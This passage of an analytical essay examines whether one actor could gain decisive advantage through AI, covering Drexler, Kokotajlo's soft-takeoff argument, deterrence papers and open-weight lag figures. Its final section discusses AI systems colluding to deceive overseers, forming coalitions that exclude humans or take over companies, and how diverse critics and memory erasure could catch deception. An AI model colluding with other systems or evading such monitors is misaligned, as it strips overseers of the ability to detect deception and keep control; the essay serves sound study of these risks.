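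He also offers a partial answer to Dai's point about motive. If AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, a bigger share would matter less than making sure that the growth happened. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, on which each doubling of an actor's resources is equally valuable. Suppose a state controls half the world's resources today. If it cooperates, it keeps half of the larger total, and its resources grow 1,000 times. If it tries to dominate and succeeds, it gets 90% of the total, and they grow 1,800 times. If it fails, suppose it merely keeps what it has now. It should gamble only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

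$$p \ln 1800 > \ln 1000$$

which means that $p$ must be above 92%. Drexler doubts that anyone could justifiably be so confident of winning an AI race.

The argument is weaker for an actor that values every unit of resources equally. With the same numbers, such an actor should gamble whenever its chance of success is above 56%. Bostrom feared an AI with this attitude to risk. Some people may also want power over others for its own sake, and greater wealth would not satisfy them.

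Drexler no longer relies on an early, quiet period of preparation. In December 2024, he was already urging strategists, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, to prepare to "pivot". He now describes a late pivot, in which governments keep competing while some of their analysts plan a defensive strategy that leaders could adopt when competition began to look too dangerous. This is more realistic than expecting governments to agree in advance, but the defences would still have to be in place before a hostile agent could act. Drexler does not estimate how long putting them in place would take. He writes that participants weigh options and that "predictions and odds" are for spectators.

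## Could one actor still outmatch everyone else?

Even if no hostile AGI agent appears, a company or government might get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest of the world. Drexler's forecast in Section 33, that the world's AI as a whole will outmatch any single system, doesn't rule this out, because one group can own many systems. A company might run ten thousand systems that together make it stronger than everyone else, even if each one is far weaker than the rest of the world's AI.

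Drexler bases the forecast mostly on how people were developing AI at the time. Many independent groups were working on many applications, and he finds it hard to imagine more AI capability inside one "box" than outside it. He also argues that a powerful new system should soon have peers, because an AI architecture is software that people can train on different data and run as often as they like. But this assumes that somebody outside the leading group gets the software, and Drexler grants in Section 34 that a leader might keep its best tools to itself. He doesn't say which outcome is more likely, but notes that governments might see advantages in either, since a single leader could be easier to control, while organisations that each held part of the technology would depend on one another.

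### From a lead to a ratio

A simple model shows how long a lead would have to be. Suppose that capability doubles every $T$ months, and that the leader is $L$ months ahead of $n$ equal rivals on the same curve. The leader is then $2^{L/T}$ times as capable as each rival, and it exceeds all of them together when $2^{L/T} > n$, or

$$L > T \log_2 n$$

With eight rivals, the leader needs a lead of more than three doubling times to outmatch them combined. That is more than 36 months if capability doubles every year, but only a little more than 3 months if it doubles every month. Bostrom's definition requires "substantially" more than everyone else combined. If that means twice as much, the leader needs one more doubling time, for a lead of 48 months with yearly doubling or 4 months with monthly doubling.

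Going from eight equal rivals to sixteen also adds only one doubling time to the lead needed to outmatch their combined capability. But rivals are rarely equal. Suppose each is $L$ months behind the one in front, starting from the leader. If $L$ equals one doubling time, the rivals have $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on of the leader's capability, and these fractions never add up to 1, however many rivals there are.

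The model is only an illustration. Nobody has found a measure of strategic capability that doubles so regularly, and the model leaves out armies, factories and territory. It also assumes that the length of the lead and the speed of progress are independent, and this assumption matters a great deal.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

The best-known argument that gradual progress could still let one actor win is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

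Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back in time, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough for world domination, although no country ever had one. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about 4 months and 3 years, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could outmatch its rivals without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because rivals who keep secrets from one another can't combine their discoveries. Each project can use only public discoveries and its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. He thought that forming a coalition to share discoveries would be harder than organising a trade embargo,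 because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did succeed would be one more project that might come to dominate.

He also expected AI projects to keep their secrets reasonably well. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaking abroad, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

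Kokotajlo later found a flaw in his argument that he said none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If one project has 90 more ideas than its rival, and the rival finds 30 a year, the rival is three years behind. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

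He compared the projects to two identical cars that speed up along a slip road, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, as public discoveries would push both projects, the distance grows slightly while the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

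In the formula, Kokotajlo had shortened $T$ and left $L$ unchanged. When shared discoveries speed everyone up, $T$ and $L$ shrink together, and the leader's advantage stays about the same. But if each project speeds up by using its own private tools, $T$ falls while the follower still reaches every point on the curve $L$ months late, so $L/T$ grows. Drexler describes this case in Section 34, where "proprietary, rapidly-advancing tool sets" drive the acceleration. What *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the dominance doctrine depends on the same condition. Its believers expect automated AI research to turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close, which is much less plausible if rivals can use the leader's discoveries.

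Kokotajlo recognised that the correction badly damaged his argument, but he didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

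### Would rivals let it happen?

The scenario so far has rivals responding only with research. Countries that saw a competitor pulling ahead would have other options, which two papers on national strategy examine.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that one state could use automated AI research to gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance that leaves its rivals' fate in its hands. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

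Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect other states to wait for this to happen. Rivals could extort insiders into tampering with training data, hack the cooling systems of datacentres, or eventually fire missiles at them. Burying a datacentre would make it take three to five times as long to build and still leave it exposed to hackers and spies. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state with much weaker AI could take part, since sabotaging a project takes far less skill than matching it.

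This constrains a leader, but only if rivals notice the danger in time and are willing to risk a war. Satellites can detect a huge datacentre but not a lead that consists of better ideas. Sabotage by foreign states would also be ill-suited to settling a contest between two companies in the same country.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that "Advantage is necessarily relative", which is Drexler's point in Section 31. They set stricter conditions for dominance, arguing that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. The improvement would have to be extremely rapid, because otherwise other states could keep up through their own projects, espionage or the ordinary spread of technology. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from credibly threatening to retaliate. Even an AI that surpassed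 everyone else at all six of Bostrom's tasks might be deterred if a few surviving missiles could destroy its datacentres.

AI could weaken that threat, however. Missile submarines deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find, and navies plan to use them for decades. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the world would have a century's worth of progress in finding submarines.

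Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would be wise not to race at all. They model the choice with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ should hold back too if

$$10p > 2p + (1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above one in nine. Very little trust is enough. But the result depends on how bad they think it would be to win. They give the lone racer only 2 because it might provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or hand a few of its own citizens enough power to end democracy. If a government valued winning alone at 12, racing would be its better choice whatever the other side did.

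Drexler conceded in Section 31 that a large gap between first and second place could be decisive. These writers fill in what he left open there, although none of them answers him by name. Kokotajlo was replying to people who cited Christiano, and the two strategy papers are about governments that might join a race.

### How large are the leads now?

The easiest gap to measure is between the best closed models, which are available only through their developers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how long open models had taken to reach scores that closed models already had. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

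Other measurements are similar. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. On Epoch AI's broader capability index, the lag had averaged four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

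A lead of 93 days would make the leader only about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubled every year, but about eight times as capable if it doubled every month. So these figures are reassuring only if progress is not too fast. Followers can also still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly \$1,000 each.

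In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If $T$ halves and $L$ stays the same, the ratio between leader and follower is squared, so a leader that was 3 times as capable becomes 9 times as capable. But if Anthropic's rivals are speeding up for the same reasons, their delay may be shrinking too, and an assessment of one company can't show whether it is.

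Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may be sensible, but it is the hoarding of ideas that Kokotajlo described, and it makes a lasting lead more likely.

Another weakness of the public figures is that they compare only released models. Leading companies use stronger models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. A company that looks three months ahead could be nine months ahead. Its closed competitors may also have unreleased models, so the true gap between first and second place could be larger or smaller than it appears.

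### Two companies, one discovery

In early December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

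The ability to find such weaknesses is a good candidate for a supercapability, since human experts had studied the field for decades and missed them. Two companies had this ability at the same time, so neither has a superpower if they are about equally good at it.

The discovery also shows a limit to hoarding ideas. In Kokotajlo's model, a hidden idea gives an advantage only until someone else finds it independently. In this case a second company did, although neither company had released the model it used.

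The example is weaker evidence of a balance than it may seem, though. Two companies can both find a weakness without being equally capable, because one may have found a more serious flaw or found it months earlier. It could have kept quiet during those months without giving its rivals any reason for suspicion. The two companies also don't check each other in a way that protects anyone else. They knew something that almost nobody else did, and other people were safe mainly because both companies chose to behave responsibly. They told the US government first and moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. This gave defenders the kind of head start Drexler hoped unopposed preparation would provide, but two less scrupulous companies could have agreed to exploit the discovery.

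### Rivals that cooperate

AI systems might make such an agreement among themselves, in which case the formula would count too many rivals. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo considered something like this more plausible than a single winner. He imagined powerful AI systems leaving the human side together to form a new coalition, much as political factions do in a coup.

Drexler argues in Section 20 that developers can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems, even if some of the systems might want to deceive their users. Collusion is easier, he says, when there are few systems, when they are similar, when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when the plan can survive a few defections. Developers can reverse all of these conditions by having many different systems propose answers and many others criticise them, erasing each system's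 memory between tasks, and giving each one only the information it needs. A single honest critic could then expose a deceptive answer.

Diversity among critics makes deception easier to catch. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the deception goes undetected with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If all ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, that probability is 80%, the same as with a single critic.

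Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this approach in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expected sufficiently intelligent systems to be able to reason about one another's code, predict one another's behavior, and make bargains they could rely on. They wouldn't need shared goals, only to see that each would gain by cooperating. Humans couldn't read the code well enough to join in, so the systems would naturally form an alliance that excluded humans.

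Drexler had already answered a version of this argument in his report. He argued that systems clever enough to infer that potential allies existed would also infer that there were systems unlike themselves, including some meant to catch them, and would see that collusion was risky. In a 2022 post on applying superintelligence without collusion, he again maintained that cooperation among AIs depends on circumstances people can influence and does not follow from intelligence alone.

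Drexler is right that collusion needs an explanation. Two systems that could each benefit from a deal may still have no safe way to propose it, and Yudkowsky's bargains require abilities that nobody has shown AI systems to have. But Section 20 is about systems whose developers control what they know, what they remember and whom they can talk to. Nobody would have that kind of control over all the rival superintelligences. There might be only a handful at the frontier, trained by similar methods on much of the same text, with long memories and daily dealings with one another. Drexler lists these as conditions that make collusion easier.
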